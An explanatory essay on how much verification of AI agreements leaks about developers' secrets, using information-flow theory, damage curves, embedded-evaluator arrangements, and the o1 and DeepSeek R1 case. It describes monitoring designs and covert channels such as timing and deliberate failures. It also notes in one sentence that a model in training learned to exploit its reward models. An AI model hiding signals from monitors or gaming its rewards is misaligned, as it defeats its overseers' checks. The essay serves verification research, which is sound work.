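# Which AI development secrets are damaged most by small leaks, and what that means for verification

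## What verification reveals and what developers want to hide

In AI governance, as in arms control, verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. The party may be a company that has promised outside checks on its models, or a state that has agreed with other states to limit what it trains. Either way, the checker has to learn something about AI systems that their owner keeps secret for commercial or military reasons, and that information can help a competitor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and counts it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines. According to the report, states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in one another's data centers, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort.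 Whether such a system can be built is a separate question from how much it would reveal, and about what.

### The ingredients and the product

Harack and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the crucial inputs to a frontier model, which is an AI model at or near the best performance of its day. Algorithms include a developer's research methods, and in particular its algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The architecture is the plan of the network, such as how many layers it has and how information passes between them. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and the batch size (how many examples go into a step). The data mixture is the proportions of different sources, such as web pages and program code, in the training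 data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The training data are enormous, but most of the other items are short to write down. A compute total fits on one line, and the central idea of a new training method may too.

Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. A trillion weights at 16 bits each fill a two-terabyte file. Anyone who obtains the complete file and has suitable hardware can run the model without having paid for the training. The first thousand bits of the file contain only about 62 of the trillion weights and are practically useless.

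### Who checks whom

The prover is the party whose AI development is being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Harack and colleagues point out that some agreements would make a state both at once, since it has to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's. A rival is anyone who would benefit from a leaked secret, and may be the verifier or someone the verifier informs.

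A designer has good reason to treat the verifier as hostile, because the agreements with the highest stakes would bind competitors. Cankaya does this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. With the United States and China in mind, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. Cankaya also assumes that the prover wants to break the rules undetected and that the verifier wants to use inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

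One answer is to let a machine examine the secret material and release only a verdict from a fixed list, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Nuclear inspections have a precedent in CIVET, a system that Cankaya cites. It uses software that both sides developed to analyze sensor readings from warheads, and shows the inspectors only a go or a no-go.

### How much a verdict can carry

Even a one-word answer reveals some information, which is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. If a rival knows that a developer used one of two learning rates but has no idea which, finding out gives the rival one bit. Identifying the right one among four equally likely candidates would take two bits, and among eight, three bits.

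A series of *N* yes/no verdicts has 2^*N* possible outcomes, so it can distinguish at most 2^*N* possibilities and carries at most *N* bits. Twenty verdicts, for example, are enough to identify one value out of 2^20 = 1,048,576. A verifier who is free to choose the questions can reach this limit by repeatedly asking whether the value is in the upper half of the remaining range.

Most verdicts carry much less information than the ceiling allows. If everyone is 99% sure beforehand that the prover complies, the verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because it is usually what everyone expected. Allowing more possible answers raises the ceiling. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya describes, an AI auditor reads private files and returns True, False, Unsure or Error, so each answer can carry up to two bits. These figures assume that only the verdict gets out. A device that can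 control when it sends its answer can hide additional information in the delay.

### From the wire to the verdict

Cankaya starts from a list of rules that rival states might plausibly want. Frontier models would have to reason in text that humans can follow, and developers would not use "neuralese" architectures, in which the reasoning has no readable form. Developers would report their AI systems during and after training, and hand over cryptographic fingerprints of every saved version and the data used to train it. They would deploy only models on an approved list, even inside their own companies. Nobody would use AI for blacklisted purposes such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, or helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear work.

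The total compute behind a model would be much easier to check, as would the split between training and inference (running finished models). Cankaya expects neither check to be enough against a prover who cheats in secret, because these aggregate figures reveal little about whether anyone is following the rules above. Two training runs of the same size can produce one model that reasons in readable text and another that does not. A data center can switch from customer service to fraud without any change in its totals. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each run of an input through the network). Checking individual workloads this way would bring prompts, answers, training data and weights within reach of the inspection, whereas checking total compute puts only one number at risk.

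His design separates recording evidence from evaluating it. Devices called network taps, placed on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside, turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Any change in the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover keeps the data and receives an identical copy of the tap's outgoing signal through a split optical fiber, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The taps do not send timestamps, because the last digits could hide a message.

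Later the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The data go into an isolated evaluation environment inside the prover's facility, which could be as small as three server racks. It holds separate computers that the prover, the verifier and a third party each trust. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the claimed computation to see whether it gives the claimed result, and screens it for violations. The computers compare results, and nothing leaves unless they agree. The output follows a format that both sides fixed in advance, and it passes through the prover's equipment, which re-sends it to strip out signals hidden in the light or the timing. Confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

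Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. If a fraction *p* of all workloads breaks the rules and every check of a violating workload detects the violation, then *n* checks catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of workloads break the rules, whatever the size of the data center. How much information leaks depends heavily on how the results are reported. Reporting 3,000 separate yes/no verdicts could leak up to 3,000 bits, while a single verdict on the whole batch leaks at most one. Also identifying one violating workload among the 3,000 would add just under 12 bits.

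The design exists on paper, and several parts still need to be built or tested. Its author published it as a working draft so that specialists could find the mistakes. He leaves open what leakage, if any, the parties should accept from technical failures and retries. This matters because a device can be made to fail deliberately to send a signal.

Even with better engineering, the verdict itself would reveal information. Cankaya considers zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to the evaluation environment. These cryptographic proofs convince the verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond what the statement implies. But if the statement is that the prover's best models comply with the ban on neuralese, a rival learns something about their architecture, however good the cryptography. The prover can limit what leaks this way by having a say over the questions. In Cankaya's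 scheme, a small trusted computer can check that both sides have signed a screening program before it runs, so the prover could refuse a series of questions that each halve the possible range of a hyperparameter.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of Claude developer Anthropic, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would adopt the approach as well, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information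 but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported.

The negotiations that followed were largely about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI both feared that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The same people said that both companies had sought strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

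Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish all its safety-related information because some of it could help malicious actors and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Press accounts differ on whether METR may see model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that architecture is off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" only as grounds for redacting what METR publishes. In both accounts, Anthropic puts architecture in the same protected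 class as its customers' data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of such terms in practice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The result resembles a manually operated verdict system, which releases the conclusion without the evidence. It also shows what a developer says it fears, though a developer has other motives for redacting too. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material is a partial check on those other motives.

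OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to the company announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, cool-off periods and publication. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds that include "IP protection", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't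 look independent at all* (2026) noted.

Redaction limits what evaluators publish, but not what they remember. No one can limit, in bits, how much a researcher remembers after reading a rival's source code for four months, and METR now has agreements with both companies. Cool-off periods and minders do for people what the split fiber and isolated racks do for machines, but they depend on contracts and good faith, whereas Cankaya relies on counting bits. They may be enough between American companies and a nonprofit that both have accepted, but they would not be enough between hostile states.

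### The same leak, different damage

Even when leaked bits can be counted, the count does not determine how much harm the leak does. Cankaya uses very different tolerances for two settings. For hidden channels out of the prover's ordinary servers, he considers it realistic to push the rate below kilobits per second and does not ask for zero. For the evaluation environment, where machines under the verifier's control handle weights, customer data and training data, he warns that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". He does not work out which of these secrets this applies to. It is hard to see how it could apply to the weights, since nine bits are little more than half of one 16-bit number in a file of a trillion. But one bit can be enough for a rival to learn whether a costly research approach succeeded.

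The useful content of a compact secret fits in a few bits to a few thousand bits, while a bulk secret is of little use until a rival has a large part of a very large file. Twenty leaked bits may therefore be trivial for one secret and ruinous for another. Anyone who sets a leakage limit, the most information about the prover's secrets that a verification system may release, has to know which kind of secret is at stake and how fast the harm grows with each further bit (the damage curve). No published study appears to rank AI development secrets by the harm small leaks do, so a ranking has to come from separate evidence on each secret.

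## How to estimate the harm done by a small leak

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer science that measures how much secret information escapes from a system. As Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider (2014), in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, pointed out, researchers had only recently begun to question the assumption that any two leaks of the same number of bits do the same harm. In place of that assumption, five steps lead from a particular secret and a particular rival to an estimate of the harm:

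1. State what the rival already believes about the secret.
2. Count the bits that separate this belief from the useful content of the secret.
3. Find the replacement cost, which is what the rival would have to spend to find the same thing out without the leak.
4. Ask whether the rival can test guesses.
5. Draw the damage curve, with leaked bits along the bottom and harm up the side.

How much information a leak gives a rival depends on what the rival already believes. Suppose a developer has picked one of 16 settings for a training run. If the rival thinks all 16 are equally likely, learning the answer gives it four bits. If it is already 90% sure of one setting and thinks the other 15 are equally likely, learning the answer gives it only about 0.86 bits on average.

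File size is a poor guide to the number of useful bits. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a house address takes 129 bits as a house number, street name and zip code, but only 69 bits as GPS coordinates, although both identify the same house. The rival may also need less precision than the developer's records contain. If a setting lies between 1 and 1,000 and only has to be right to within a factor of two, the rival has to distinguish only about ten answers, which takes a little over three bits.

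A leak can save a rival no more than the secret's replacement cost. If the rival could repeat the developer's experiments for $5 million, or hire someone who knows the answer for $2 million, getting the answer for free saves it at most $2 million. An estimate should also count the time saved, since in a close race the months may matter more than the money.

A rival can test a guess if it can recognize the right answer without the owner's help. Someone guessing a password can try to log in. A rival laboratory can train a model with the setting it guessed and see whether the results improve. By contrast, a laboratory that guesses the date of a competitor's next release has to wait to find out whether it was right.

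A damage curve shows the harm to the secret's owner, but the rival's savings are usually easier to estimate and can stand in for it. The two may differ, because a leak that saves a rival $1 million can cost the owner much more if the owner loses its market lead as a result.

### How far a few bits can improve a guess

Suppose first that the rival gets only one guess. If its best guess has a probability *p* of being right before the leak, *b* leaked bits can raise its chance of guessing right to at most 2^*b* × *p*. Three bits, for example, can raise a 1% chance to at most 8%.

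A message of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* forms, and the rival has a best guess for each. The probability that a given form arrives and that its guess is right is at most *p*, because no single value of the secret was more likely than *p* before the leak. The rival's overall chance of guessing the secret is the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 2^*b* × *p*.

This bound is an average over the messages that might arrive, so an unlikely message can reveal more. If a rival asks whether a password is one particular string and the answer is yes, that single bit reveals the whole password. But a yes was almost impossible, and the average weights each answer by its probability.

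The *b* in the bound also has to count possible messages rather than average information. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats the example of a system that reveals the entire secret one time in eight and nothing otherwise. It leaks only an eighth of the secret's bits on average, which makes a one-in-eight chance of losing the whole secret look fairly safe. For the same reason, a yes/no verdict counts as one full bit in the bound even when everyone expects it to be "compliant".

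A rival who can test guesses can work through the list of candidates until it finds the right one, so the secret's safety depends on how long the list is. A leaked bit that splits equally likely candidates into two equal groups halves the list and the time needed to go through every candidate. The rival can also find the missing bits itself by testing guesses, but each additional missing bit roughly doubles the work. Whether a leak does harm depends on how that work compares with how much the rival is willing to do.

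### Sixteen settings at a million dollars each

Suppose that a rival wants to know which of 16 equally likely settings works best. Each trial costs $1 million, and the rival recognizes the right setting when it tries it. It may be lucky the first time or need all 16 trials. On average it needs (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, at a cost of $8.5 million. Leaked bits that each halve the list reduce the cost as follows:

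| Bits leaked | Settings left | Average cost | Saved by the latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | $8.5 million | – |
| 1 | 8 | $4.5 million | $4 million |
| 2 | 4 | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 2 | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| 4 | 1 | $1 million | $0.5 million |

The first bit saves the rival more than the other three together. This damage curve is front-loaded, meaning it rises fastest at the start. A verification system that released a single bit about the setting could do more than half of the possible damage.

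A leak saves a rival less if the rival already has a good guess. A rival that was 90% sure of one setting would try that one first and spend $1.8 million on average. Leaking the complete answer would save it only $0.8 million, compared with $7.5 million for a rival that had no idea.

The ability to test guesses matters just as much. Suppose the right setting shows its advantage only in a full-scale training run, and the rival can afford only one. Success is worth $16 million to the rival, and its chance of picking the right setting is 1 in 16 without a leak and doubles with each leaked bit. The four bits are now worth $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million in turn. The secret and the leak are the same as before, but the curve is now back-loaded because the last bit is the most valuable.

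### A 128-bit password

A random 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that checks a billion values a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Leaking 60 bits shortens the search by a factor of more than a billion billion, but it still takes over 9,000 years. With 70 bits leaked it takes about nine years, with 80 a little over three days, and with 100 less than a second. Almost all the harm comes from bits between the 60th and the 100th, and the point at which the search becomes practical depends on the attacker's patience and computing power.

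Each leaked bit halves the search here, just as it does for the 16 settings. The curves differ because the harm depends on what the rival would have done without the leak. A laboratory that was going to spend $8.5 million on trials benefits from every trial it can skip. A leak that cuts a search from 10^22 years to 9,000 years doesn't help the rival, because it wouldn't run either search.

A short formula covers both cases. Let *v* be what the secret is worth to the rival, and *c*(*b*) the cost of finding it after *b* leaked bits. A rival searches only if the search costs less than the secret is worth, so its profit is *v* − *c*(*b*) or zero, whichever is larger. The damage is the increase in that profit:

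*D*(*b*) = max(0, *v* − *c*(*b*)) − max(0, *v* − *c*(0))

If the secret was worth searching for even without a leak, the damage is the saving in search cost, *c*(0) − *c*(*b*). Otherwise, the curve stays flat until the remaining search costs less than *v*.

Some damage curves are steepest in the middle. Suppose the right one of the 16 settings were worth only $3 million to a rival. Finding it would cost $8.5 million on average, or $4.5 million after one leaked bit, so the search would not be worthwhile. A second bit lowers the average cost to $2.5 million, which leaves the rival $0.5 million better off. The third bit adds $1 million to that gain, and the fourth adds $0.5 million. The shape of a damage curve therefore depends on the rival as well as the secret, and the same secret can have a front-loaded curve for a rich rival and a back-loaded one for a poor rival.

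The password also shows that a compact secret need not have a front-loaded curve. It has only 128 bits, yet leaking the first 50 would make no practical difference. A 50-bit limit on leaks would be safe for the password, but it would allow 12 times the leakage needed to reveal the training setting.

### Bits of unequal worth

So far, each secret has been a single item that the rival either finds or does not. Most real secrets have parts, and some parts matter more than others. Alvim and colleagues developed worth-based information flow for such secrets. They divide a secret into fields and assign a worth to every combination of fields. The worth can represent what an adversary gains by learning that combination or what the owner loses. The worth is never negative, and adding a field to a combination never reduces it.

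One of their examples is a bank record with a ten-digit PIN and a ten-digit telephone number. Leaking either one gives away up to about 33 bits. The telephone number is public, but a leaked PIN can do the customer considerable harm, so they give the PIN a much higher worth. A measure that only counts bits would rate the two leaks as equal.

Two fields can also be worth far more together than separately, as with an encrypted message and its decryption key. Similarly, a learning rate tuned for one architecture may be almost useless to a rival who does not know the architecture. If so, adding up separate damage curves would underestimate the harm from leaking both. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to consider what else the rival already has or is likely to get.

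Information that seems harmless has some of the worth of whatever it helps someone infer. Alvim and colleagues cite an estimate that zip code, date of birth and gender together identify a person 60% of the time, and suggest giving that combination at least 60% of the worth of the person's identity. They also allow a lower worth when the inference takes a lot of computation. For example, a public encryption key determines the matching private key in principle, but computing the private key would take so long that the public key should be worth less.

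The paper also proves that bit-counting with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, corresponds to the special case in which only the complete secret has any worth. That assumption fits a password quite well but fits a research program poorly, because a rival can profit from learning one of ten findings. The framework does not supply the worths, so for AI secrets they still have to come from estimates of replacement cost.

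Another way to put a value on a leak is with a gain function, which gives the rival's payoff *g*(*w*, *x*) for choosing a guess or action *w* when the secret is really *x*. A guess that is close or partly right can also earn a payoff. Without a leak, the rival chooses the *w* with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *g*(*w*, *x*) over all possible secrets, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the rival gives to each. After a leak, the rival updates these probabilities and chooses again. The value of the leak is the average improvement in expected payoff. The guessing bound also applies here, so a leak of *b* bits can multiply the rival's best expected payoff by at most 2^*b* as long as no payoff is negative. A common criticism of this approach is that it is hard to find a gain function that fits the situation.

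The value of a leak to an attacker is the difference between their expected payoffs with and without it. The ratio of those payoffs can be badly misleading. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a database of random ten-bit passwords for 1,000 users, from which one user's password leaks. The leak multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords by 1,024, but that chance remains negligible, rising from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990. The chance of correctly guessing the password of one user of their choice rises by the same factor, from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. If the payoffs are in money, the difference is the attacker's expected profit before the costs of the attack.

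Information can be worthless because it does not change anyone's decision. In another example from that paper, 1 person in 125 has a cancer, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 7% of healthy people. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. "No cancer" is still the better guess, so the test has no value to someone who only wants to guess right. It has considerable value to someone who gains 124 times as much from correctly identifying a cancer as from correctly ruling one out. Similarly, a hint that a research direction is somewhat more promising than it looked is worthless to a rival who still would not pursue it, but could be worth millions to one who is about to decide whether to.

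An owner may not know what a rival values, and values change. The paper gives the example of someone's favorite dish, which is fairly harmless information today but could become sensitive if researchers linked the dish to a disease. If the owner knows what the rival believes, it can quickly compute the most the rival could gain from a leak, over all payoffs within a fixed range. If it knows the payoffs but not the beliefs, finding the beliefs that make a leak most damaging is much harder. This problem is NP-complete even for a rival who only wants to guess the secret in one try, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Owners therefore have a good reason to find out what rivals already know.

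### Kilobytes and terabytes

Estimates of how many bits AI secrets contain are scarce. Dean (2025) gives some in *Security Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. He defines a successful theft as getting 1 KB of the most useful 10 KB of text or code in a leading developer's sensitive information from the past month. Stealing the weights of a frontier model means moving about 2 TB.

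Dean says that stealing the insights requires a data rate "around a million times lower" than stealing the weights. His own figures, 2 TB for the weights and 1 KB for the insights, give a much larger ratio of two billion. Either way, security measures that make it impractical to copy the weights could do nothing to stop someone from copying the insights.

A kilobyte stores 8,000 bits, or about 170 words of English. The useful content is less than 8,000 bits because a knowledgeable rival could predict much of the text. The 3,000 separate verdicts in Cankaya's sampling example could leak more than a third of that text as stored, but fewer than 200 of a model's weights.

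These sizes are a forecaster's assumptions. Dean did not measure how much useful information a laboratory produces in a month, and he warns that many of the predictions are highly uncertain. He also does not show why the threshold should be 1 KB, or how the harm grows as a leak approaches that size. The first hundred bytes might contain the one result that matters, or a rival might need several pages to understand any of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the general idea that insights are small, calling them "often conceptually compact", but leaves it to others to judge specific insights.

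### Leaks that an adversary chooses

One objection to counting bits is that an adversary will choose which bits to leak. A random kilobyte from a laboratory's servers would probably be part of a log file or a picture, whereas Dean's kilobyte comes from the laboratory's most useful text. A leak chosen by someone who knows what to look for can be worth far more than a random leak of the same length.

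In the example with 16 settings, how much a rival saves from one yes/no answer depends on the question. A rival who asks whether the right setting is among the first eight saves $4 million on average. A rival who asks only whether it is setting number seven saves about $0.94 million on average, because the answer is usually "no".

The economists Radner and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing to a decision-maker. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that this depends on how one measures and selects the information. Under the measure it proposes, information has diminishing returns, and even the first small amount has some value in any non-trivial decision. If someone selects the information that is least useful for the decision, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. A damage curve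 for random leaks could therefore be flat at the start even when the curve for leaks chosen by an adversary is already rising.

The curve should therefore assume that the most damaging bits leak first. The guessing bound needs no such adjustment because it already covers the worst choice. Mestel proves this for systems in which an attacker interacts with the secret's owner and the outcome depends only on what the two of them do. The largest number of different outputs the attacker could see under any one strategy sets the limit. The same limit holds if the attacker wants a different secret that correlates with the one it asks about.

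The flat part of a back-loaded curve protects the owner only if the limit applies to every run rather than to the average, because an adversary can gamble. Sixty bits of a 128-bit password are useless, but suppose a verification device may leak 60 bits on average. A device under the rival's control could stay within that average by sending the whole password with probability 60/128, or about 47%, and nothing the rest of the time. Capping the number of possible messages prevents this. With at most 2^60 messages, including silence, the rival's chance of getting the password right in one guess stays below one in a hundred billion billion.

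Small leaks can add up over the life of an agreement. Mestel's main result is that the total leak from a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states grows either in proportion to the running time or only with its logarithm. A monthly yes/no verdict can carry 120 bits over ten years. If the system instead reports only the first violation and then stops, there are 121 possible histories (a first violation in any of the 120 months, or none), so the total leak is less than seven bits.

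Assuming that a leak reveals the most damaging information possible can overstate the harm when the prover can refuse questions, as in Cankaya's design. But refusing only helps if the prover recognizes a damaging question, and it doesn't protect against a device that someone has secretly altered to choose its own messages.

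## Research methods and directions

A laboratory may need months and a large computing budget to find out whether a research approach works, but one sentence can reveal both the approach and the result, such as "letting the model practice reasoning and rewarding correct answers works." That isn't enough to build a model, but it can change what a rival does next, whether the approach succeeded or failed.

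### Insights small enough to overhear

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of how to protect such secrets in July 2026, for the research organization RAND. Their definition of an algorithmic insight includes both the idea and its implementation, whether it applies before, during or after the main training, or when the finished model is running. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

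They describe insights by six properties. The first two columns of this table summarize the properties, and the third adds what each one implies for the damage curve.

| Property | What it describes | What it implies for a small leak |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much there is to communicate, from a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Sets how many bits a rival needs |
| Access | How many people need the insight for their work | Makes a leak likelier but no more harmful |
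| Medium | Where the insight exists: code, documents, weights, someone's memory | Determines which inspections could expose it |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | A rival who can already infer it gains little from a leak |
| Transferability | Whether it works for other models, hardware and tasks | Widens the circle of rivals who can use it |
| Shelf life | How long it stays useful, and how soon others will find it | Caps the time a leak can save |

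Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The mechanism was one of the most important ideas in the field, yet participants in their workshop said that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

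This finding rests on expert judgment rather than measurement. The workshop, held in San Francisco in May 2025, included 20 experts in AI research and security, half in person and half asynchronously. They rated which attacks were feasible for which adversaries, and whether the proposed defenses would stop them. Nobody asked them to rate the harm a theft would do, and the study explicitly leaves that harm unquantified. The study is good evidence that insights leak easily, particularly through people, but it can't be used to rank those insights by how much harm their theft would do.

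One of its illustrations also shows how hard it is to share only a harmless part of a compact secret. A researcher on a data team needs to know something about another team's training recipe. At the third of five security levels, a colleague writes her a sanitized summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the composition of the data, leaving out the techniques themselves. An attacker who breaks into her team's systems would get only the summary. But if the efficiency varies in an unexpected way, the summary may contain exactly what a rival would pay for.

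### A yes and a no help different rivals

Suppose that trying an approach costs a rival $50 million, and that the approach is worth $200 million to it if it works. Trying is worthwhile if the rival gives the approach more than a 25% chance of working. Now the rival learns from a leak whether it works:

| | Leak: "it works" | Leak: "it fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Rival who would not have tried (chance below 25%) | Gains $150 million | Gains nothing |
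| Rival who was going to try (chance above 25%) | Gains nothing, except perhaps time | Saves $50 million |

News that an approach works is dangerous to leak to rivals who had dismissed it, and news that it failed is dangerous to leak to rivals who were about to invest in it. The number of bits leaked doesn't measure this danger. For a rival who gave the approach a 20% chance of working, the news that it works carries log2(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits, and is worth $150 million. For a rival who gave it a 30% chance, the same news carries 1.7 bits and is worth nothing.

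A developer that knows whether the approach works can read the damage from the table. Someone who has to set a limit without knowing this needs the average damage across both possibilities. If the rival believes the approach has a probability *p* of working, the average is *p* × $150 million below the 25% threshold and (1 − *p*) × $50 million above it. The average peaks at $37.5 million at the threshold, where the rival is undecided. It falls to $1.5 million when *p* is 1% and to $0.5 million when *p* is 99%.

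A research team usually has to try many variants of an approach, and early ones often fail even when the approach is sound. Knowing that someone else has succeeded can keep a team going when it would otherwise have given up, so a leak confirming that an approach works may also be valuable to a rival who has already started.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

The best-documented recent case began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), revealed the direction of OpenAI's research but little of the recipe. OpenAI had taught the model to think productively through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Performance kept improving with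 more of this training and with more time to think before answering. The company described the training as highly data-efficient. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems on the first try, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI's announcement did not include the training algorithm, the rule for giving rewards, the starting model or the training problems. OpenAI published o1-preview's chains of thought for several example problems but hid the raw reasoning from users. Its stated reasons included user experience, the option of monitoring the reasoning, and "competitive advantage".

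Outsiders tried to reconstruct the rest. *o1 a technical primer* describes a model that learned to search for solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search algorithm. It also acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* starts from the same few sentences of the announcement. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people. A rival that believed this would have started by hiring people to write such reasoning.

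### What DeepSeek had to find out

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It published the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company first trained a version called R1-Zero without examples of human reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large language model from December 2024, and used simple rules to assign rewards. A math answer earned a reward if it matched the known solution, and a program earned one if it passed a set of tests. The model also had to put its reasoning between designated tags. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

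The algorithm, which DeepSeek researchers had developed earlier, is short enough to explain here. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* gets a reward *r*(*i*). Its advantage is

*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The full algorithm also limits how much the model can change in one step. The formula is short enough to fit in a text message, but using it required a 671-billion-parameter model and software to generate and check answers at very large scale.

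Guo and colleagues also learned not to use neural reward models, which are networks trained to judge answers, for reasoning tasks, because the model being trained learned to exploit their weaknesses. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so they built R1 with additional stages that alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning. R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the December 2024 version of o1.

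It is still disputed whether R1 also learned from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on those models' outputs. In a revised version of their report, Guo and colleagues state that the base model's training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but say they did not intentionally add such text in the last phase of pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count "distillation from reasoning models" among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success, but the distillation described in the R1 report is mostly from R1 to smaller models.

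To rule out such contamination, Guo and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. The method can therefore work without any text from o1. That doesn't prove that R1 was trained without such text, and R1 scored much higher, at 79.8%.

### What one public fact was worth

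Withholding the recipe protected OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek for about four months. It is much harder to say how much the announcement itself helped DeepSeek, because nobody can rerun those months without the announcement.

Learning that reinforcement learning improves reasoning was arguably worth little to DeepSeek. The company was already using it for that purpose, although its earlier work had depended heavily on supervised data that took a long time to gather, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). A company that was going to pursue the approach anyway belongs in the bottom row of the table, where learning that "it works" only saves time.

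But DeepSeek's first attempts failed. Guo and colleagues started with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. A team could reasonably have concluded from this that the approach didn't work. Knowing that OpenAI had made it work would have been a strong reason to try again with a bigger model. Bigger models did improve substantially. Guo and colleagues don't mention OpenAI's announcement in their account of these failures, so its influence on the decision is a guess.

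Even a reliable estimate of the total effect would not give the value of one bit. The announcement contained several facts, including that the gains continued with more training and more thinking time, and it came with a model that people could use and study. The case is consistent with a single "yes" having saved DeepSeek months or almost no time.

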